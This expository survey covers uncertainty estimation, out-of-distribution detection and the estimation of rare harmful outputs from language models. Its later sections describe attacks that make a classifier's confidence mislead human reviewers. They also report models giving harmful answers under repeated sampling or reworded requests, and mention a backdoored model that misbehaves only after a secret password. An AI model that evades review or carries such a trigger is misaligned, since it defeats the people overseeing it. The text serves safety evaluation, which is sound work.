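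*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) later removed the remaining overconfidence by adding a Gaussian process to a trained network. The addition barely affects predictions near the training data, but its variance grows with the cube of the distance from them, faster than the square of the average gap. Far from the data, confidence therefore falls to an equal probability for every class. The method works because the training data leave the Gaussian process prior almost unchanged, so the extra uncertainty far away is built in by design rather than learned from the data.

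### Faithful sampling and worse answers

In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, sampling from a nearly exact posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not do much better on new kinds of input, which suggests that approximation is not the main problem. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on familiar images and slightly better at detecting unfamiliar ones. For house numbers, its AUROC was 0.881, against 0.853 for the ensemble, but the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.991 with a tiny fraction of the computation. On images with noise, blur and other corruptions, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the least accurate of all the methods compared. When the corruption was severe, even a single ordinary network did better.

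In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) investigated why a Bayesian neural network can do worse than an ordinary one on corrupted images. Their Bayesian network classified 44% of strongly pixelated CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although it was more than 5 percentage points more accurate on clean images. Their explanation starts with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. If black is represented as zero, the weights attached to those pixels are multiplied by zero in every training example. These weights don't affect the network's predictions on the training data, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise later turns the corners grey, the network multiplies the grey values by weights drawn at random from the prior and passes the results to the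 next layer.

An ordinary network avoids this because weight decay pulls unused weights to zero, so the corners don't affect its output. Weight decay also pulls the glare weight b in the stop-sign classifier to zero, whereas a Bayesian classifier trained on daytime images keeps every value of b that the prior allowed.

In a classifier as simple as that one, the random values of b lower the confidence but don't change the answer, because positive and negative values cancel, which they do not do in a deep network. Suppose a hidden unit outputs max(0, redness + b × glare), where b has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a sign with a redness of 0.5 and a glare of 5, the output is 0.5 if b is zero, but averages about 2.3 if b is random. The next layer receives a strong signal for redness that comes mostly from glare.

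Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, such as a fixed relationship between neighbouring pixels. Noise tends to break such relationships, whereas shifting or rotating a picture tends to preserve them, and the Bayesian networks performed better with shifts and rotations. By the same analysis, deep ensembles and dropout sampling are more robust because they stay close to ordinary training, which sets the unused weights near zero.

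This makes it hard to judge an approximation by its results on corrupted images, because the less faithful methods do better there. The problem seems to come more from the prior than from Bayes' rule. The prior treats a corner pixel as just as likely to matter as any other, though corner pixels clearly matter less in images of handwritten digits. Artificially sharpening the posterior, another proposed remedy, helped with some kinds of noise but worsened results for other corruptions, and brought little improvement on average.

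### What the prior implies about functions

A prior over weights is hard to interpret because people have beliefs about how signs look, not about the values of individual weights. But the prior and the network's design together imply a prior over functions, which determines the uncertainty far from the data.

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe studied the implied prior without approximate inference in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021). With suitable priors, a network with infinitely wide layers becomes a Gaussian process, so its posterior can be computed exactly. For ReLU networks, the exact uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data. The prior variance varied between inputs, and the covariance between two inputs did not behave like a measure of distance. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave similar results for networks of ordinary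 width.

A correct posterior can be certain about a dark picture even when the training data contain only bright ones. In a ReLU network without constant terms, halving every pixel value halves every score, whatever the weights are. If the data fix the scores for a daytime photograph, they also fix the scores for the same photograph at a tenth of the brightness. All the networks in the posterior then agree about the dark version, so the epistemic uncertainty about it is zero. Real networks have constant terms, which weaken this effect.

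D'Angelo and Henning found a related problem with real images. They trained infinitely wide ReLU networks on pairs of handwritten digits, using exact Bayesian inference, and found that uncertainty was much lower for one picture of clothing than for one of the new digits.

The network's design can change this behaviour. Networks built from cosine functions, or from bell-shaped units that respond only near certain inputs, imply a prior much like the Gaussian process with the common kernel. Their uncertainty rises away from the data, at least in problems with few dimensions. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compared activation functions (the formulas hidden units apply to their inputs) in small Bayesian networks. The choice of function hardly affected accuracy, but far from the data some networks were smoothly overconfident and others were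 erratic. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a Gaussian process classifier gave probabilities of around 50% for unfamiliar inputs, whereas all the ordinary ReLU networks gave probabilities near 0% or 100%.

Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to choosing a prior. Izmailov and colleagues found that a wide range of prior variances gave good results on familiar images. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same small data set well with two different priors over the weights, but the uncertainties away from the data were completely different. The road-sign developers could try ten priors, get 99% accuracy with each, and still have ten different values of u(x) for a night sign.

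### Better priors

One reply to these results is to put more knowledge into the prior. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer that depends on the training inputs but not on their labels:

prior covariance of the weights = α × (covariance of the training inputs) + ε × (identity matrix).

The number α sets the overall scale, and ε is very small. Weights can vary in the same directions as the training inputs but must stay near zero in all others. This prior improved accuracy on corrupted images in most tests and made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network was still worse than an ordinary one, and a convolutional network for digits needed a different prior.

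The new prior can also remove useful uncertainty. Suppose the stop-sign classifier sees a night sign with a redness of 0.5 and a glare of 1, and the redness weight is known to be 2. If b has a prior standard deviation of 5, the probability of "stop" is 58%. With a standard deviation of 1 it is 70%, and with 0.1 it is 73%, the same as if glare were ignored. The data-aware prior would be close to the last case, because glare never varied in training. This helps if glare is irrelevant, like noise in the corner of a picture, but if glare does affect how signs look to the camera, the classifier no longer warns of it by lowering its confidence.

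Function-space priors are a more direct approach. The developers describe how they expect the function to behave, for example with a Gaussian process. They then either choose a prior over weights that produces similar functions or build the description into the approximate inference. According to D'Angelo and Henning, every such method they examined requires a set of inputs on which to enforce this behaviour. Outside that set, the network's outputs are unconstrained. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on examples of unfamiliar data. The road-sign developers would need to include pictures resembling night scenes in the set, but would not need to label them.

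Recent work moves the prior from the weights to the data, partly because modern networks are so large. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) objects to priors on weights because many weight settings produce the same function and a change in the weights has no clear meaning for the predictions. It also notes that some theoretical guarantees about a network's error weaken as the number of weights grows, and derives one that does not. But such guarantees concern the average error on the distribution behind the training data, so they would not cover a night sign.

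*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) treats the distribution that produced the training examples as unknown. The method draws many plausible versions of this distribution, each a random mixture of real training examples and imagined ones from a base distribution, and each version leads to a different network. With 990 real examples and a prior strength of 10, imagined examples would make up 1% of a mixture on average. The paper argues that this method preserves uncertainty where there are no data, which the usual variational methods often fail to do.

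For road signs, the networks will probably disagree at night if the imagined examples include night scenes with varied labels. There is no particular reason to expect this if the examples resemble the daytime photographs. The prior is still an assumption, but developers can inspect a set of imagined photographs more easily than a distribution over millions of weights.

### Evidential networks

Evidential networks are designed to avoid both priors over weights and repeated sampling. In one pass, a single network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters work roughly like counts. For a choice between 30 and 50, the counts (50, 50) would suit the half-hidden sign, because they mean the chances are almost certainly close to even. The counts (1, 1) would suit a night sign for which the network has no evidence, because they make every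 probability of a 30 equally plausible. Both average to 50%, but the total count distinguishes chance from ignorance. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers consider these methods state of the art for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that a network cannot learn such counts from labels in the usual way. Labels can show that a predicted probability is wrong, because they reveal how often each outcome occurs. No label shows how unsure a learner ought to have been about that probability. A common training loss averages the ordinary loss over the predicted distribution. With a squared loss for a coin toss y, which is 0 or 1, this gives

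average loss = (mean prediction − y)² + variance of the prediction.

Reporting uncertainty only adds to the loss, so the learner does best by reporting none. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it would report complete certainty that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, just as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

Most evidential methods therefore add a penalty for moving too far from a flat distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a large family of these methods would learn from unlimited data. The ideal count for each label is

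1 + (true probability of the label) / λ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.01, the counts for the half-hidden sign are (51, 51) however many photographs the developers collect. Real epistemic uncertainty about such signs should shrink towards zero as photographs accumulate. Here a setting that the developers chose determines it.

The formula applies only to inputs that occur in training. At night, the network may output any counts unless its developers train it to give flat distributions on unfamiliar examples or tie the counts to a density estimate. Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which they can do well despite measuring uncertainty poorly. They improved the results by training one network to imitate the spread of predictions among several others, each fitted to a random resample of the data.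 This requires much of the training computation that evidential networks were meant to avoid.

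## How can uncertainty estimates be tested on inputs nobody has collected?

Every method described so far can estimate uncertainty for a night photograph. To check that estimate, the road-sign developers would need labelled night photographs, which they do not have. They can test the methods on the photographs they do have, but the result, like test accuracy, describes only one sample at one time and is open to the same criticism.

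Suppose that one method gives every photograph a 1% chance of error, and a more cautious method gives 1% by day and 50% at night. At night, the Brier score (where lower is better) averages

q × (1 − u)² + (1 − q) × u²,

where q is the classifier's true error rate at night and u is the stated uncertainty. The cautious method scores 0.25 whatever q is. The other method does better than that if q is below about 25.5%, and worse if q is above it. Mishra and Lone's three daytime models made errors on 28%, 28% and 16% of night signs, so the cautious method would win for two of them and lose for the third. A test by day would give both methods the same score.

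### Which inputs should count?

A single score for the whole input space has to be an average, and an average needs a weight for every input:

overall score = sum of W(x) × (score at x) over all inputs x,

where the weights W(x) add up to one. Equal weights may look like the neutral choice, but they make real photographs irrelevant. Suppose that a stop sign fills 500 pixels of a picture, and that each of these pixels needs a red value in the upper half of its range for the sign to look red. A random picture meets this condition with a probability of 1/2^500, or less than one in 10^150. With equal weights, a method that was suitably unsure about noise would get an almost perfect score even if it was wrong about every photograph a camera has ever taken.

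Weighting inputs by how often they occur in actual use (the operational profile) makes more sense, but a profile fitted to daytime photographs gives night photographs almost no weight. Judging a method by its worst result instead of its average requires no weights, but a single bad picture among more than 10^16,000 would then decide the score, and probably no practical method would pass.

Researchers who assemble a benchmark give each kind of input a weight, even if they don't write the weights down. If they use 10,000 pictures of textures and 10,000 of handwritten digits as unfamiliar inputs, each kind has a weight of one half and night signs have a weight of zero.

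### No free lunch outside the training set

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is better than another on unseen inputs in general if every possible way of labelling the inputs counts equally. Loosely stated, for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error outside the training set for as many labellings as B does.

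Three night photographs, each of which could show a 30 or a 50, have eight possible labellings. A classifier that answers 30, 30, 50 gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under another three, and none right under the last, an average of 1.5 correct answers. Any other set of answers has the same average. The daytime photographs do not rule out any of the eight labellings.

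The theorem applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the model that does best on held-out data. Wolpert showed that, averaged over all labellings, this does no better outside the training set than choosing the model that does worst on that held-out data.

The theorem applies to counts of errors. Wolpert noted that with other measures, such as squared error, some algorithms do better on average than others. In the example, a classifier that gives each label a probability of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, while one that gives its preferred label 90% averages 0.41. So if all labellings were equally likely, the right estimate for every night photograph would be 50% for each label.

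However, treating all labellings as equally likely is a strong assumption. It makes a world where darkening one pixel turns a 30 into a 50 as likely as one where similar pictures share a label. The road-sign test is overwhelming evidence against this assumption for daytime photographs, because guessing between even two labels would get 990 or more of 1,000 right less than once in 10^277 tests. The developers have no such evidence of their own for night photographs, so they have to assume that a 30 in the dark still looks more like other 30s than like a 50. Mishra and Lone's results suggest this is mostly true.

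### Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs

Detecting that an input is unfamiliar might be easier than estimating the chance of an error. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if the algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the training data grow, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up.

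Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable without restrictions on the familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because the two groups can overlap. Suppose both include photographs taken at dusk. Either accepting or rejecting a dusk photograph can then be a mistake, since it could come from either group. The better choice depends on how common dusk is among the unfamiliar photographs, and the training data contain no information about that.

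Fang and colleagues proved that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Without overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but that hardly helps in practice. Even with a single familiar class, the simplest case, the set of candidate detectors must include almost every possible rule for accepting and rejecting pictures. No network is large enough to represent all those rules for 48-by-48 pictures.

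In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) worked out which further assumptions are enough to make detection learnable.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No |
| They are more than a distance τ apart | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and one of them has a smooth density | Yes |
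| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, with two or more features |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes |

"Yes" here means that enough data will eventually suffice, though we may not be able to say in advance how many examples that takes. If the familiar region also has a limited size, assuming either a gap or a smooth density lets us fix that number in advance.

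In the case with a gap, the detector accepts a new picture if it lies within τ of some training picture, and rejects all others. It never accepts an unfamiliar picture, and it raises fewer false alarms as training pictures are added. But if the familiar pictures filled a box with 20 features and sides 10τ long, covering the box would take more than 10^21 training pictures. The developers would also have to know τ, and a dark photograph of a 30 may well be closer to a daytime 30 than some daytime photographs are to each other.

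Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that detection can work when unfamiliar images differ clearly in content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### AUROC and rare inputs

Researchers usually test uncertainty estimates on one collection of familiar inputs and one of unfamiliar inputs, and report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Fang and colleagues point out that the AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but someone who has to act on the flagged inputs needs to know how many of them are unfamiliar.

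Suppose that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar photographs and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for both groups, its AUROC is 0.99, better than most of the results in the previous sections. Now suppose that one photograph in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 photographs, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of real alarms is

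95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%.

The same detector would do well in a car that takes a fifth of its photographs at night. Of 100,000 photographs, 20,000 would be unfamiliar, and 19,000 of the 23,000 alarms (83%) would be real. If only one photograph in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.1%, with the detection rate unchanged, for half the alarms to be real.

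### Risk and coverage

An alarm can be real in this sense but unnecessary, because the classifier may read the night sign correctly. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) call out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined". Earlier researchers wanted to detect new classes, for which the classifier has no correct label. More recent ones argue for detecting failures, including those on familiar classes under new conditions.

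A risk-coverage curve measures the detection of failures. The classifier answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The road-sign test set gives these points:

| Photographs refused | Coverage | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 20 at random | 98% | 9.8 on average | 1.0% |
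| The 20 snowy ones | 98% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Exactly the 10 errors | 99% | 0 | 0% |

Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, the AURC, where lower is better. At low coverage, the curve depends on very few answers. If the classifier's most confident answer is wrong, the curve starts at a risk of 100%. A newer variant, the AUGRC, divides the number of errors by all the inputs instead of only the answered ones, so in a test set of 1,000 inputs the same mistake counts as 0.1%.

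These curves come closer to measuring what a driver cares about than the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs does, but they need correct labels and still describe only the inputs in the test. Suppose the developers add 250 night photographs, a fifth of the new total, and the classifier gets 70 of them wrong. If its uncertainty is as low for the night photographs as for clear daytime ones, refusing the 20 snowy photographs leaves a risk of 74/1,230, or 6%, instead of 0.4%.

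### Large comparisons

Several recent studies have tested many detectors on many kinds of input. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 networks. The networks had the same design and the same ImageNet training images, but different training methods. The researchers tested the detectors on eight sets of unfamiliar images, ranging from new objects similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures.

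The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of detector and training method explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. The best detector overall ranked only 5.15 out of 21 on average across the networks, so another detector was often better. Many detectors did best on the network trained in the standard way, probably because researchers had developed them on it.

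The network's accuracy was not a reliable guide either. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly. The road-sign developers could therefore not assume that the detector that won a published benchmark would work best on their own network. They would also lack a set of unfamiliar images for tuning the detectors' settings, which Krumpl and colleagues had.

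Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 uncertainty scores using risk-coverage measures, and divided the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar images. On unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network. For convolutional networks, scores based on the class outputs before softmax did best on near images, and those based on distances and angles between features became more competitive on more distant images. For vision transformers, a newer design, the leading scores mostly measured the part of an image's features that a simplified model of the familiar features could not reproduce.

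They then tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network from eight measurements of its features on the training data, without using any unfamiliar images. On a second type of convolutional network, the gap between the best score on the predicted shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any fixed choice. Part of this gain comes from judging each shortlist of about eight scores by its best member, since a developer would not know which member that was. Random shortlists of the same size also beat the fixed choice, though by less. On ImageNet networks and vision transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

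Both studies used images chosen to be unfamiliar. Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data*, used changes that occurred during real pharmaceutical research. Their data came from 15 laboratory tests of possible drugs, each covering 5,082 to 92,161 compounds. They divided each test's history into time spans, trained models on one or more spans and evaluated their predictions of later results. The usual alternatives, splitting the data at random or by chemical structure, tend to make the task too easy or too hard.

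They compared ensembles, dropout sampling, a Bayesian neural network and two methods of recalibration. Large changes over time made the uncertainty estimates worse, and the size of the changes depended on the type of laboratory test. A split by time is perhaps the closest available imitation of inputs that nobody has collected, because the later inputs had not been collected when the training data was gathered. The road-sign developers could do the same by holding back their latest months of photographs. This would test their estimates on gradual changes, such as new sign designs, but not on a first drive at night.

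Some algorithms try to predict how accurate a model will be on new inputs before anyone labels them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such algorithms, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. The algorithms worked for some changes in the inputs, such as artificial corruptions, but not reliably for complex real-world changes.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it is a mistake to use an ordinary classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs. Feature collapse can occur here too. For example, a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is a cat if the aeroplane happens to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

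The problem occurred in a network that had learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, which it had not been trained on, overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Another problem with confidence is that a classifier can be unsure about familiar pictures for good reasons. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects and have more than one correct label. Confidence scores separated these pictures from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In another test, Li and colleagues took 14 networks trained on ImageNet and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the common confidence scores then also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

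They also examined the usual remedies. One is to train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of other pictures. This improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes by more than 10%. Another is to add a class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network assigned bottles and cans to that class, but it often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes.

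Their argument against epistemic uncertainty is less convincing. They reason that unlimited familiar data would shrink the posterior to a single model, so epistemic uncertainty would disappear even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. This assumes that familiar data can determine every weight, but daytime photographs could not determine the glare weight in the stop-sign classifier. Their experiment with a Bayesian last layer does show that the problem can occur, since detection got worse as the training data increased.

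The best reply is probably that a classifier contains more information than its last layer does. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, softmax confidence separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 0.677. Li and colleagues describe this confusion between unfamiliar images and ordinary errors. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics from both early and late layers, had an AUROC of 0.897 in both cases. It did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it was measuring something other than doubt about the label. The road-sign developers could use it alongside softmax confidence, which is good at finding ordinary errors.

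Training on more varied data also helps. A network that has learned from pictures of almost everything is more likely to represent the differences between an aeroplane and a cat. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that both detection scores it compared across network sizes, including the Mahalanobis distance, worked better with larger pretrained networks. Li and colleagues agree that broad training helps, but found that some errors remain. They trained a simple classifier on the features that the largest network they tested produced for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Its AUROC on similar-looking new classes was still more than 0.05 short of perfect.

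The reply shows that these detectors often work, which the argument does not rule out. It does not guarantee that they will work on a new kind of input, and given the impossibility theorems, no other method can guarantee this without assumptions. The dispute may matter less for night signs, because the labels are familiar and the driver needs to know whether the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues think many users would be better served by a model that handles such changes well than by one that flags them.

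### Attacks on uncertainty estimates

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to mislead the classifier. An attacker can corrupt its uncertainty estimates without changing any of its answers, by altering each picture slightly so that the classifier becomes less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong.

Suppose that after such an attack on the road-sign test set, each of the 990 right answers has a confidence of 60% and each of the 10 wrong ones has 99%. Accuracy is still 99%, so someone who monitored only accuracy would notice nothing. But the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is now zero. If the developers sent the 100 photographs with the lowest confidence to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see only correct answers. Testing uncertainty estimates on ordinary photographs therefore gives little information about how reliable they would be under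 attack.

### Choosing a threshold

To act on an uncertainty, a system needs a threshold above which it abstains. If the uncertainty is a correct probability of error, the threshold follows from the costs. The classifier should answer when

u(x) < (cost of abstaining) / (cost of a wrong answer).

If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as handing control to the driver, the classifier should abstain whenever u(x) is above 1%. But the developers do not know whether the stated u(x) is correct for night photographs. Many detectors output a distance or a density rather than a probability.

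Developers therefore often choose the threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms on familiar inputs. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.99, and with one photograph in 1,000 unfamiliar, the options include these:

| False alarms on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Alarms per 100,000 photographs | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 1,082 | 7.7% |
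| 0.1% | 58% | 158 | 37% |

The developers can measure the first column on daytime photographs. The second column depends on how unfamiliar photographs score, and the figures here assume two equal bell curves. Without examples of night signs, the developers cannot tell whether a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would catch 58% of them or almost none.

A 2021 review of research on certifying machine learning for safety-critical systems found no principled rule for setting such thresholds. The right choice also depends on what happens after an alarm. If a car passes 100 signs an hour, a false alarm rate of 5% would interrupt the driver about five times an hour, and the driver might soon ignore the warnings. A rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm every ten hours, but the car would act on more wrong answers without warning.

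## Can the chance of rare failures in language models be estimated before any is seen?

A language model accepts any text as a prompt, so its input space is enormous. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. Before release, developers might test a model on thousands or even millions of prompts. That is enough to measure an error rate of 1%, but some failures, such as giving working instructions for a chemical weapon, are serious enough to matter even if they occur only once in 10 million prompts.

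| Prompts | Expected failures at one in 10 million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost 100% |

If a language model fails on one in 10 million prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts would almost certainly show no failures, yet a billion uses would produce about 100. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 tests without a failure exclude only failure rates above 0.03%, at 95% confidence. That still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

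Language models usually choose their words at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% in the first test but only 64% in the second, so the first test, with one answer per request, missed the difference between the models.

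The overall chance of failure is therefore

sum of P(x) × r(x) over all prompts x,

where P(x) is how often prompt x occurs in use and r(x) is the chance that a random answer to it is a failure. Researchers have two main ways to estimate such small chances. They can make failures more common and correct for having done so, or they can extrapolate from ordinary behaviour.

### Searching for failures or extrapolating to them

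The first approach is importance sampling. It uses the same weights as the example of the car on the mountain pass, but here the tester chooses where to sample. Suppose a model fails mostly on prompts with a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester writes 1,000 prompts, half of them with the word, and 300 of the prompts with the word cause failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, so the estimated failure rate is 300 × 0.000002/1,000, or six in 10 million. Ordinary testing would need about 5 million prompts to find three failures. But if failures are also caused by a second word that the tester doesn't know about, the estimate will probably be too low.

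In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) was a particular target token, a harmless event. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, with each token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution to find the true probabilities, and chose targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was then limited to roughly 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

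One kind of importance sampling measured how much each token in the prompt raised the target's score and drew the helpful tokens more often. Another changed prompts one token at a time, in a random walk that favoured high target scores, so it could also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The extrapolation methods do not need any failing prompts. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and calculates how often the gap should be zero. The other uses activations, the values that the network computes from a prompt, taken just before the final step. It splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion combinations. For example, a failure might require both parts to be extreme, when each is extreme in one run in 10,000. Both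 would be extreme in only one run in 100 million, but about 43 of the combinations would have both. The estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated parts need not be.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so an error by a factor of ten counts the same for a common token as for a rare one. It punishes underestimates more: an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

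| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, but none of the methods was precise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. The recombination method did not match importance sampling even with more runs, which suggests that the recombination method's assumption of independence was wrong.

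Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that make the model fail. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can easily estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. Searching for failures would be similarly hard in a language model that misbehaved only after a secret password.

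### A dispute over scoring

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found a weakness in the scoring. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. A developer who needs the estimates would not have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest targets, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

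The paper's own method works with activations instead of prompts. It keeps the activations with the highest target scores, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If 10% pass each round and the target outscores every other output after seven rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^7, or one in 10 million. With a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the other. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombined activations did better because they tended to give estimates that were too high. The paper's method also assumes a distribution for the activations, and it badly underestimated the probabilities of some targets where that assumption was wrong.

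Another approach avoids sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates statistics of the activations layer by layer. Parulekar and Liu note that this method can outperform sampling even for rare events, but it was designed for networks with random weights, not for trained language models.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

In other work from 2026, Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and estimated r(x), the chance of a harmful answer to it. They added a fixed pattern to a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then used importance weights to correct for the change. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a chance of around one in 10,000.

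Another model reworded each request 25 times, with no attempt to trick the model under test. For Phi-4, one rewording of a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate r(x) for one prompt can therefore be a poor estimate of r(x) for another prompt with the same meaning.

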